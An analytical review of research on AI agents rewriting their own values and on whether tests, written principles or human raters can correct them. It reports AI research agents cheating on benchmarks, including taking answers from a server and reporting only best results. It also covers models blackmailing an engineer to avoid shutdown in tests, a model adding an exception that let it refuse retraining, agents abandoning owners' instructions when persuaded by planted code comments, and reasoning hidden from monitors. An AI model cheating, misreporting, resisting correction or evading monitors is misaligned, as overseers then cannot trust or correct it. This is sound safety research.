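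Tallam then ran a pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It replaced the judge with a numerical measure of how far an answer's meaning was from that of an agent with the original text and no memories. By this measure, 78% of the change remained in GPT-4o mini and 80% in Haiku. But the memories this time were 50 general technical questions and answers, written by an experimenter, that did not argue for decisiveness. Their presence alone may have changed the answers. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at the start and 575 after the restoration, perhaps because the model was copying the short answers in its memory.

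A larger study should help to separate these explanations. Tallam planned 2,700 answers across six conditions, but the May 2026 version of the paper reports no results from the study. One condition restores the text and also clears the memories. Its outcome is almost certain, as Tallam acknowledges, because the model would receive the same input as at the start. Another condition uses irrelevant text of the same length as the memories and should be more informative, since it can show whether the content of the memories matters or just their presence.

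### Coding agents that revise their values

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026), agents revised their stated values while working towards a measurable goal. Each agent used Claude Opus 5 to improve a program over 15 sessions, starting each session from the code it had last saved.

The value statements followed the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which sets openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Each value was expressed as a programmer's working habits, such as a preference for bold changes (openness) or proven methods (conservation). One control group had no values, and the other had irrelevant text of similar length. The researchers ran each version ten times on each of six tasks.

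In the main experiments, the system restored the original statement of values before every session. The openness runs had their largest advantage on ALE-Bench, a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon within strict limits, where all ten beat all ten conservation runs. Every conservation program worked column by column, while every openness program searched more freely shaped regions. The advantage was smaller on most other tasks and absent on the puzzle game 2048.

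The researchers then let agents edit their statements in every session, but only on ALE-Bench. The table gives the average final scores in thousands.

| Starting statement | Statement fixed | Agent could revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 572 | 557 |
| Self-transcendence | 559 | 548 |
| No values | 550 | 552 |
| Irrelevant text | 550 | 542 |
| Self-enhancement | 547 | 541 |
| Conservation | 512 | 537 |

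The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from about 60,000 points to 20,000. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. In a preliminary reading, the researchers found that most revised statements had become highly specific to the task and that statements tended to grow to several times their original length.

Self-revision therefore reduced the harm of the worst statement but also lost much of the benefit of the best one. The agents did not know other statements existed, so an agent with the openness statement could not tell that its own was unusually good.

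Some of the loss may come from the rewording alone. When the researchers reworded the openness statement as strict rules or as a list of outcomes to value, each version was about 30% longer and scored 560,000 or 561,000, well below the original. A statement can apparently become less effective even when its meaning stays much the same. Similar rewordings of the conservation statement had no consistent effect, so rewording does not easily explain why conservation improved.

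### Ignoring a statement without editing it

An agent can also leave its instructions unchanged but stop following them. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents an AGENTS.md file that favoured one value over another. In one version, the agent had to export user records with personal details intact, under an authorised agreement. In the opposite version, it had to anonymise them. The agents then completed 12 coding tasks. In some runs, the code included comments arguing against the instruction. The researchers ran each version ten times with each of three models.

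GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke the instruction to export full records when comments contained appeals to privacy, but almost never broke the instruction to anonymise when comments contained appeals to usefulness. The pattern was similar when the instruction was to put speed ahead of security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini broke that instruction every time the comments contained arguments for security.

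Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, abandoned the instruction to anonymise when comments argued for more useful data, and told the user it was doing so. All three models were given the same code, so their training probably explains much of the difference. The comments clearly mattered too, because deliberate violations were rare without them. But some privacy comments mentioned auditors and large fines, and the study does not establish that those arguing for more useful data were equally persuasive.

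Whether this counts as correction depends on whose values the agent is meant to follow. A model's developer might welcome its reluctance to export personal data, but a company with a lawful reason to export the data would see the agent as disobeying a legitimate instruction. An attacker who can edit the code could also exploit this tendency by inventing a security concern that persuades the agent to ignore its owner.

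Behavior can drift without any such pressure. In *ContextEcho* (2026), 17 of 23 models presented themselves noticeably differently after a long coding session than after filler text. Compressing the conversation into a summary did not reliably reverse the change.

### Two explanations

In several of these experiments, a statement that differed from a model's usual conduct became weaker. Ruthless characters gained a few protective boundaries, the openness and conservation statements had less effect, and two models abandoned instructions that went against privacy or security. One explanation is that each time a model rewrites its statement, its trained dispositions may move the text a little closer to what it would have written unprompted, much as a chain of learners converges to a shared prior. The other explanation is that the agent replaces general principles with whatever seems useful for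 the task.

Both would make different statements more alike. Suppose sₜ is how much caution a statement calls for after t revisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Let m be the level the model would choose by itself, and k the level that suits the task. A simple model of one revision is

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + a(m − sₜ) + b(k − sₜ)

where a and b are the strengths of the two pulls. The gap between two agents with different starting statements is multiplied by (1 − a − b) each time. Neither m nor k affects the gap, so its shrinking does not show which pull is responsible.

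If the gap falls to a third over 15 revisions, then a + b is about 0.07. The next table shows where statements that start at 80 and 20 would end up if only one of the pulls existed. The model's own level is 60, one task suits a level of 90, and another suits 10.

| What pulls on the statement | Started at 80 | Started at 20 | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own level, on either task | 67 | 47 | 20 |
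| The task that suits 90 | 87 | 67 | 20 |
| The task that suits 10 | 33 | 13 | 20 |

The gap shrinks from 60 to 20 every time, but the final levels differ. An experiment would therefore need at least two tasks that favour opposite values. The model's dispositions are the more likely cause if the statements move towards the same level on both tasks, while the task is the more likely cause if they move in opposite directions.

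Liang and colleagues allowed self-revision on only one task, so their scores can't separate the two explanations. The task-specific wording suggests that the task shaped the text. But if the agents had been learning which values suited the task, the openness statement should have kept its advantage, and it didn't. The statements may also have converged less than the scores did, since a long list of task notes could bury the original principles without contradicting them. To test this, readers could try to sort the revised statements into openness and conservation without knowing where each came from. If they could do so easily while the agents behaved alike, the statements would still express different values but no longer make the agents behave differently.

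Another test would be to give models with different training the same starting statements and the same task. If trained dispositions influence how the models edit the statements, the final versions should differ. Grok's behaviour with private data suggests that they might, although the models in that experiment never edited the text. Running the desert simulation with blank profiles would show what a model writes about itself when it has no role to react to.

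### Testing whether a new statement changes conduct

*Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) directly tests whether revising an agent's stated persona affects its behaviour. After each revision, the old and new versions responded to the same situations. Each response received a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it showed the intended change in goals, strategies, actions and manner. The average rose from 0.43 to 0.96 in one set of revisions, and from 0.34 to 0.65 in another.

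The average gain across all 48 pairs of responses was only 0.23. In 16 pairs, from two of the six sets of revisions, the old version already had the highest possible score. The agent already behaved as those revisions described, so they did not cause the behavior.

The revised persona also seems to have had an effect of its own, separate from the other lessons the agent had learned in the same period. In the test's paired comparisons, an agent with the revised persona but without those lessons did better than the old version 76 times, tied 44 times and did worse 24 times.

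The same approach would work for the revisions that agents wrote in the desert. In one pilot run, Mire, a character who began with no moral boundaries, added five, including one that protected other people. Researchers could give Mire's original profile to one agent and the revised profile to another, neither with any memories of the desert, and have each negotiate to buy something from a person who badly needs the money. If the agent with the revised profile offered fairer terms over many trials, the new boundary would have changed the agent's behavior as well as its description of itself.

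## Which outside standards can make the loop correct itself?

An agent that rewrites its own values can change both its conduct and the standard used to judge it. In the loops with the best record of correction, the model could not change the standard, which was a result that someone could check, a written description of good conduct, or human judgement.

| Standard | What it can catch | What it misses | How it can lose its independence |
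|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable result | Failures that someone has learned to measure | Rare, new or unmeasured failures | The model cheats, or learns the test without losing the fault behind it |
| Written text | Bad conduct in any situation its principles cover | Whatever the model misreads | The model in training interprets the text |
| Human judgement | Problems nobody anticipated | Hidden facts, and work too long or technical to follow | People come to share the model's views |

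### Faults that a test can measure

In *Value Dynamics*, replacing the judge was enough to lower a model's risk-seeking after it had risen. The strongest evidence for correction on a larger scale comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had Claude Opus 4.8 fix ten kinds of misconduct in other models, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy and violations of privacy. Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method and the data for it, trained a model for about 30 minutes, read the model's scores on several public benchmarks, and tried again.

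The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model's gap is the distance between its starting score and 100, so a model that goes from 60 to 90 has closed 75% of its gap. Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception, they closed 85% on average, and one run took more than 150 attempts. Six experienced researchers who worked on deception under the same rules closed 20% on average, but they couldn't revise their methods after seeing a score, so the comparison favours Claude.

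The best methods also worked on a benchmark Claude had not seen during its search, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. So Claude had done more than fit the tests it was given.

For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. To get better examples, Claude nudged the model away from flattery by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote. This gets around the lack of spread in the breeder's equation by supplying the good drafts that were missing.

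In these runs, Claude chose lessons for another model. Anthropic also describes a test closer to a family of models improving itself. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, before most of that version's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap with just over 2,000 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full training, closed 72%.

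As with SEAL's reading test, the model cannot raise its score by lowering the standard, but it can still cheat. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents' work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39. Claude had previously cheated by taking test answers from a remote server and by reporting only its best results. The monitor was the same model as the agents it watched, so it may have shared their idea of what was acceptable. It also depended on the agents revealing misconduct in their written reasoning. This kind of monitoring may get harder, because Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

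An honest agent can also raise a score without doing what the researchers wanted. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of three case studies from Arcadia Impact, found that models often misunderstood the intent of an alignment task when a metric was used as a proxy for it.

Some failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. Anthropic rejected methods that damaged any of a fixed list of abilities, but a method could have damaged something not on the list without anyone noticing. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model in a continuing loop would go through.

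### A written text that the model interprets

A written principle can apply to situations that no test includes. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, developed a way to train on such principles at Anthropic. They began with a model that had learned from human ratings to be helpful but not to avoid harm, so it would readily explain how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The training went as follows:

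1. The model answers prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies.
2. It criticises its answer in the light of one principle, drawn at random from a list of about ten, and rewrites the answer. It can repeat this several times with other principles.
3. The researchers fine-tune a pre-trained model on the final versions.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that fits a principle better.
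5. These choices, mixed with human ratings of helpfulness, train a preference model, which is a separate judge that gives any answer a score. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to score well.

No person labelled answers as harmful or harmless for this training, yet human raters preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human ratings of harm. The researchers had told these raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The new method was partly designed to reduce evasiveness, so this instruction may have favoured the assistant it produced.

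The gap between writing and grading may also extend to values. In the same experiment, the original model gave harmful advice but could identify the harm when the researchers asked it to look. A model can therefore apply a standard it doesn't follow, at least when someone else supplies the standard.

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company adapted this method to personality, beginning with Claude 3. Researchers write a list of traits, such as open-mindedness and a commitment to telling people the truth even when they would rather hear something else. Claude writes messages relevant to a trait, such as questions about values, and is then shown the traits and writes several answers to each message. It ranks its own answers by how well they fit its character, and researchers train a preference model on the rankings. Claude generates all the data, but the researchers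 check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

In both methods, people write the text, and it stays the same however the model changes. But the model judges which answers follow it. Bai and colleagues describe their preference model as a distillation of a language model's interpretations of the principles. Suppose a model tends to avoid disagreement, and one of the traits it is being trained to have is open-mindedness. It might rank a vague answer above a frank one as more open-minded. Training would then make the model vaguer, and the rankings would not reveal the mistake.

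This splits the agreement term of the breeder's equation into two parts:

agreement = fit between the text and the intended values × fit between the model's reading and the text

Each fit is a correlation across the candidate answers, and the product is exact only if the model's misreadings are unrelated to the flaws in the text. Improving the wording of the principles helps very little if the model reads them poorly. Suppose the fit is 0.9 for the wording and 0.6 for the model's reading, so that the agreement is 0.54. A loop that keeps two of six answers, with a spread of 10 points, would then move the trait by about 5 points a round. Perfect wording would raise that to just under 6 points, while a perfect reading would raise it to almost 9.

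A model may also add to the text. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write prompts for generating training documents that would make it believable that an AI would accept correction from people even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that let a model decline to carry out a change itself if it found the change abhorrent. After training, the model never consented to objectionable retraining, although the same technique had worked for other beliefs. This is one user's anecdote, and the training might have failed even without the exception. But the exception was easy to miss because it was in the prompts used to generate the documents.

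### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a text can correct the model that interprets it. Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov's team used three tests of this kind, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option before and after training on different sets of examples, all written by Claude.

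| Training examples | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good conduct | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| A set of the same kind, almost three times as large | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without its final rewrite | 19% |

Training on thousands of examples of an AI turning down almost the same temptation made only a modest difference. To produce the examples with ethical reasoning, the researchers gave Claude an extra instruction while it wrote, such as to think carefully about its uncertainty and respect established rules. They removed the instruction before training.

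The advice examples were very different from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it with them. They also worked with just 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 85 million for the larger set of test-like cases. Claude drafted and revised each situation, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

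Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote these lessons and learned from them. With an outside text to guide it, a model corrected one of its own serious faults almost completely. But this was a single round, and people designed every step. They also picked Sonnet 4 as the writer partly because Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove. The last row of the table also doesn't prove that the constitution caused the improvement, because removing the final rewrite took away both a second draft and a close look at the constitution. A version in which Claude rewrote its answers without the constitution would separate the two effects.

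The researchers also tried teaching values earlier in training. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, all written by AI. In the best case, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that training was also designed to make the model less harmful, so it was a fairly weak test of whether they would last.

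Another problem with training on cases like the tests was that it lowered the rate of misconduct on the tests without improving the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The examples had probably taught it what to do in one recognisable kind of trap. Good conduct in that trap is compatible with more goals than an explanation of why the action is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues favour an account like this, though they acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They add that this kind of training makes misconduct harder to detect, because a test is less informative once a model has practised for it.

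This seems to conflict with the research by Chen and colleagues, whose agents trained models against benchmarks and got improvements that generalized. Part of the explanation may be that Chen's test of generalization was narrower. A method that reduced deception on several benchmarks also reduced it on one more, whereas Kutasov's audits looked for many kinds of misconduct. Chen's agents also had to improve several benchmarks at once, which makes a narrow fix less likely to succeed.

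In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov's results, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was setting out research priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team, so these claims aren't comparable with experimental results. They also don't contradict Kutasov's results, which concern particular tests on older models. But Anthropic had applied Kutasov's methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, so Lindsey probably wasn't criticising outdated training.

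One of Kutasov's own findings may reflect the same weakness. Models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, and the difference persisted in Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn a lot about the character in the text without consistently treating that character as itself.

### When people stop being an outside signal

People can notice faults that no benchmark measures and no principle mentions, but their feedback can also teach a model new ones. In Anthropic's work before Constitutional AI, human raters rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant learned to avoid controversial questions. People also struggle to review long technical work. Each of Arcadia Impact's automated research runs produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the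 wrong impression.

A more basic problem is that the people who judge a model may also have learned from it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them with added authority, and then learn from the people they have influenced. Developers treat the resulting feedback as independent evidence and users treat the model as an independent source, so both count some of the same opinions twice.

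The mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements of it and tells the AI what they currently believe. The AI combines these beliefs and announces the result, which people use to update their own beliefs. The AI weights each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and each person weights the AI's confidence by λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as just as reliable as one's own.

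When the AI announces a belief, each person takes up λ₂ of its confidence and later passes λ₁ of that back. With N − 1 people, the AI gets back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ times the confidence it sent out, on top of any new evidence. The group will almost certainly converge to a wrong answer if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

and to the right one otherwise. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, only a quarter of the confidence comes back, and the echo dies away. If both weights are 0.2, four times as much comes back on each trip. The echo then grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the errors in the earliest measurements end up outweighing everything that people observe later.

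With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, so if the weights stayed the same, it would look almost unavoidable for a chatbot with millions of users. The researchers point out that people trust each voice less as a group grows, so the weights would shrink as N rises. The people in the model also never talk to one another or learn that the AI has been listening to them. Anyone who knew it was listening could discount its announcements. The model also assumes that people are estimating a number with a correct value. For questions of taste or morality, it can explain why opinions might converge, but it can't show whether they converge to something wrong.

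Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, gave them opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and had them repeatedly consult an authority that summarised what the group believed. The group moved to one extreme on all four topics. However, because GPT-4.1 Nano played both the people and the authority, the group may have drifted towards that model's own leanings, as in iterated learning, rather than only amplifying the opinions it started with. The simulation also gave the group no new evidence.

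Their real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They then measured diversity as

D = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

where T is the number of concepts in the tree and B is the number on the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. If the tree has a million concepts and a typical pair shares a branch of 1,000, D is 0.5. If pairs usually have nothing in common but the root, D is 1.

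They concentrated on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The changes in trend when WildChat switched to a new version of a model were more suggestive. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on those dates would point to the new version. On the main measure, the diversity trend bent downwards at all three dates they could examine. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect was negative on all six measures, but statistically significant on only two.

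The researchers say they don't know what caused these drops and call the evidence early-stage. People's messages respond to what the model just wrote, so a model version that gives more uniform answers could immediately narrow the conversation without changing anyone's beliefs. The data also contain no ratings, so they can't show that people had become worse judges. Qiu's team propose randomised experiments to find out, which companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run.

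If the effect is real, it matters most in loops that keep collecting new ratings, like the one Roe and colleagues imitated with DPO. Users whose tastes had moved towards a trait could push the next version further in the same direction. A developer could compare their ratings with those of people who rarely use the model, or with ratings the same answers received several years earlier. The newer model couldn't have influenced the older ratings, but they would also miss anything people had since learned for good reasons.

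### Checks that fail together

Each of the three standards catches things that the others miss, so using all three could solve much of this, provided they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, one fault in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they tend to miss the same faults, as many as one in ten can.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that errors of this kind could lead researchers to believe that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. The version posted to a forum gives several reasons to expect shared errors. Research agents have the same weights and training data, human researchers share biases, and separate results often rest on the same assumptions. A safety argument that treats these results as independent can fail even when no single piece of evidence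 is wrong.

The same could happen in a learning loop. If Claude interprets the constitution, another copy of Claude looks for cheating, and the human raters use Claude every day, the three checks are less independent than they appear. Developers could estimate the overlap by planting known faults in a model and counting how often the checks miss the same ones. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise on their own, so the true overlap could be larger than the estimate.

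## Would a nearly aligned agent choose lessons that improve its values?

People have to design and maintain tests, written principles and human ratings, and they can't check everything, so an AI system that looked for its own faults would help a great deal. According to one well-known argument, a system with nearly the right values would do this. According to an older argument, a capable agent will protect whatever values it already has, including bad ones. Each argument applies to a different kind of agent, so whether a trained language model would correct its values or protect them depends largely on which kind it resembles.

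### The argument for a basin

The optimistic argument comes from Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible agent, in Christiano's broad sense, helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. An ordinary agent designing its own successor would prefer one that shares its preferences, so any distortion in them would persist or get worse. A corrigible agent would instead prefer a successor that shares its overseer's preferences. Even with only a rough idea of what those are, it can work out that the overseer would want that idea improved. Many different starting values therefore lead to the same final values, and developers don't have to get an agent's values exactly right at the first attempt.

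Choosing a lesson is a small version of designing a successor, because the agent that has learned the lesson is slightly different from the one that chose it. Suppose an assistant flatters people a little too much and can pick its next set of exercises. If it wants what its developers want, and knows that they dislike flattery, it should pick the exercises in candour. ("Wants" here means only what the agent's choices tend to bring about.)

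For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. The agent knows that its values, or its picture of the overseer's values, may be wrong.
2. It wants the error fixed, even when fixing it doesn't serve its other goals.
3. It can tell which lessons would fix it.
4. The lessons have the effects it expects.

Most of Christiano's essay defends the idea that an agent could want to be corrected. The agent Christiano has in mind does what its overseer would approve of now, including letting the overseer correct it. It switches off when the overseer presses the off button simply because the overseer wants it off. Predicting what the overseer wants in such a case takes little understanding of human values, and Christiano expects agents to get better at this kind of prediction as they become more capable. An agent that accepts correction only as a means to some long-term goal is much less reliable,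 because it has a reason to resist correction if its goal differs even slightly from the overseer's.

Christiano described the argument as "not at all formal". Some small changes to a mind would still take it out of the basin, and an agent that has learned to be corrigible may fail in situations unlike its training.

The evidence suggests that an agent may struggle to tell which lessons would help. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, advice about other people's dilemmas corrected Claude far better than bare examples of good conduct in situations like the tests. A model that chose the lessons that looked most relevant would probably have picked the less effective examples, even if it sincerely wanted to improve.

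### The argument for staying the same

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any intelligent system will protect its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes. An agent that wants to win at chess expects to win less often if its future self stops caring about chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this tendency goal-content integrity.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. In one version of their model, the agent acts on the world at each step and also picks the utility function that it will use at the next step. It can make any change at any time. The agent tries to maximise

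V = expected value of u(1) + γ·u(2) + γ²·u(3) + …

where u(t) is the score for step t, between 0 and 1, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

The result depends on which utility function the agent uses to score later steps. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent that should be playing chess finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The swap looks perfect if the agent scores its future with the new function, but terrible if it uses its current one, because its future self will no longer try to win. Everitt and colleagues proved that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of a change and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent may still make changes that leave its behavior essentially the same, such as speeding up its calculations.

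"Harmless" here means that the agent keeps the goals it started with, which is good if those goals were right but entrenches any errors in them.

An agent can also fail to foresee that a lesson will change how it acts, and then it has no reason to reject one that would damage its values. Current systems seem closer to this case. For instance, the reward for creating programming puzzles doesn't make a model consider how the puzzles will affect its refusals.

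The theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the best choice available. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this assumption. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, its loss is at most about 2ε/(1 − γ), the same bound as for an agent that can't modify itself, so its slightly wrong values stay slightly wrong.

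An agent with the right values that chooses slightly badly can do much worse. If each choice may fall short of the best one by ε, its worst-case loss after t steps is

loss = min(ε/γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit grows tenfold about every 22 steps. By step 67 the agent may have lost everything it could have achieved from then on. This happens because the agent discounts future losses. It counts a loss 22 steps away at a tenth of its size, so a change that will ruin its conduct later can look like a trivial mistake today.

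This is a worst case that assumes unlimited self-modification and no outside correction. I wouldn't read it as a forecast for language models. It does show that an agent with good values can lose them if it is careless about what it lets change them.

### One choice between two lessons

A small example shows where the optimistic and pessimistic arguments diverge. Suppose an assistant can stay as it is, scoring 10 for helpfulness and 2 for candour, or retrain and score 7 on both. If it gives helpfulness a weight of w and candour a weight of 1 − w, staying is worth 10w + 2(1 − w), and retraining is worth 7 for any w.

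| What the choice is based on | Weight on helpfulness | Stay | Retrain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own values | 0.8 | 8.4 | 7 | Stay |
| The overseer's values | 0.5 | 6 | 7 | Retrain |
| The agent's estimate of the overseer's values, slightly off | 0.6 | 6.8 | 7 | Retrain |
| The agent's estimate, further off | 0.7 | 7.6 | 7 | Stay |

An agent that judges by its own values stays as it is, as expected from Everitt's result. An agent that serves its estimate of the overseer's values retrains only if that estimate is below 0.625, the edge of the basin, where the two options have equal value. An agent with an estimate of 0.7 therefore declines the retraining it needs, even though it is trying to serve the overseer's values.

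The edge depends on how much the agent has to give up in retraining. If retraining left helpfulness at 8 instead of 7, the edge would rise to about 0.71, and the agent with an estimate of 0.7 would accept. Even an agent that judges by its own values will accept a lesson if it gives up little of what it values. For example, retraining that yielded 9.5 for helpfulness and 6 for candour would be worth 8.8 to the agent in the first row, more than the 8.4 it gets by staying as it is. Goal-content integrity blocks improvement only where the agent has to give up something it values more, so developers could avoid some of the resistance by designing lessons with smaller trade-offs.

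An agent that knows it may be wrong about the overseer's values can also gain by asking. Suppose it thinks the overseer's weight on helpfulness is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The average is 0.7, so without more information it stays and expects a value of 7.6. If it asks first, it will retrain when the answer is 0.5, for a value of 7, and stay when the answer is 0.9, for a value of 9.2. The expected value is then 8.1, half a point higher than without asking. An agent that is certain the weight is 0.7 expects no gain from asking, and an agent that serves only its own values has no use for the answer.

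This reasoning assumes that the lesson has its expected effects. If retraining instead left the assistant with 7 for helpfulness and 4 for candour, the overseer would value the result at 5.5 and would have been better off with the original. The agent would have become worse even though it made the right choice given the information it had.

The theorem and the basin argument are compatible because an agent whose utility function is "whatever the overseer wants" can protect that function forever while revising its estimate of what the overseer wants. In Everitt's framework, this kind of learning does not count as self-modification. Christiano similarly replies to Omohundro that an agent that serves its overseers' preferences won't guard its utility function against them, because they care whether it does. Omohundro had treated preferences about one's own utility function as an odd exception,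 but Christiano expects them to be typical of powerful AI.

In a language model, the goal of serving the overseer and the estimate of what the overseer wants are much less cleanly separated. Researchers can't point to one set of weights that holds the goal and another that holds the estimate, and fine-tuning may change both. Training the model to be more candid could correct the estimate and, as a side effect, make the model less inclined to accept the next correction.

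### If the overseer is wrong too

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai (2022) pointed out that the overseer may have distorted values as well. People can give too much weight to the ideology of their day, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or reward one another for sounding certain. They may also be careless about new technology, including messages that an AI has written to persuade them.

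Suppose users enjoy agreeable answers and give helpfulness a weight of 0.7, but would settle on 0.5 if they thought it through. An agent that infers their current weights perfectly will skip the retraining. It then scores 6 under the weights they would reach on reflection, when retraining would have given it 7. Because the agent faithfully follows its overseers' current weights, its behavior now includes their mistake.

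Dai argues that for a corrigible AI to be safe, the people and the AI together would have to start from distorted values and drift towards what people truly value. But if that drift would happen from a wide range of distorted starting points, an AI that tried to learn human values directly could benefit from it too, and corrigibility would lose some of its special advantage.

Abram Demski replied that the basin is probably broad if people are careful enough, though narrow in some directions. Good habits of thought, such as checking which principles work in practice, may correct themselves more easily than particular moral opinions. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, because by Dai's generous estimate about three people were working full-time on the relevant philosophy.

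Another commenter defended Christiano by comparing two chains of successors. Copying errors build up if each AI copies its values from the one before, but not if every AI refers back to the same human overseers. With independent random errors of 2 points per generation, 25 generations of copying would typically be off by about 10 points, while an AI that refers back to the overseers would still be off by about 2. Carrying a model's weights forward resembles the first chain, and restarting from the original model resembles the second.

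I think this answers the worry about copying errors well, but it only partly answers Dai. The reference point has to stay fixed, and Qiu and colleagues' model of people and chatbots learning from each other gives a reason it might not. The reference point also has to be worth returning to. Some people doubt that "true values" means anything beyond what careful reflection would converge on. If they are right and reflection doesn't converge, there may be no fact about whether the overseer is wrong.

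### Can an agent reason its way in?

Christiano's agent starts out wanting correction, whereas Roger Dearnaley (2024), in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, argues that a sufficiently capable agent with roughly the right values could work out for itself that it needs correcting. Dearnaley sets three conditions. The agent must be willing to keep changing how it ranks outcomes. Whoever makes the changes, people or the agent, must aim them at what humans want. And the changes must add up to progress without ever taking the agent out of the basin of attraction.

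The willingness to change is the hardest to reconcile with Everitt's result. Dearnaley accepts that an agent can't use its present utility function to decide whether to replace it, because the answer will always be no. The agent has to recognize that this answer is uninformative and decide on some other basis. Dearnaley suggests using the purpose people built it for. Dearnaley's earlier essay, *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, treats misalignment as a design flaw that people or the system itself should repair, like a flaw in anything else people make.

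But an agent can understand what it was made for without caring about it. It could agree that its builders made a mistake and still be content to stay as it is. Dearnaley acknowledges that the agent must already care about what people want, so the argument about purpose can't persuade an agent that doesn't. It may still help one that cares but hasn't realised that its values need work. Dearnaley also warns that language models learn from human writing and may pick up human self-interest from it.

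Dearnaley compares meeting the requirement for steady progress to a large scientific research project, which the people and the AI together must be able to carry out. A weak model could meet the other two conditions and still make itself worse, much as a small model ruined its own accuracy in one of Fan and colleagues' experiments.

### Faults that appear only later

Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, accepts that developers and a cooperative AI can fix the faults they see, but argues that they will run out of visible faults before they reach the important ones.

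Gillen asks the reader to imagine building a new kind of cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. Leaks and bad handling show up at once, and the builders fix them. But the ship has to survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of rust. More trips around the lake won't help with that, so the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. For an AI, the ocean might be the situation after it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

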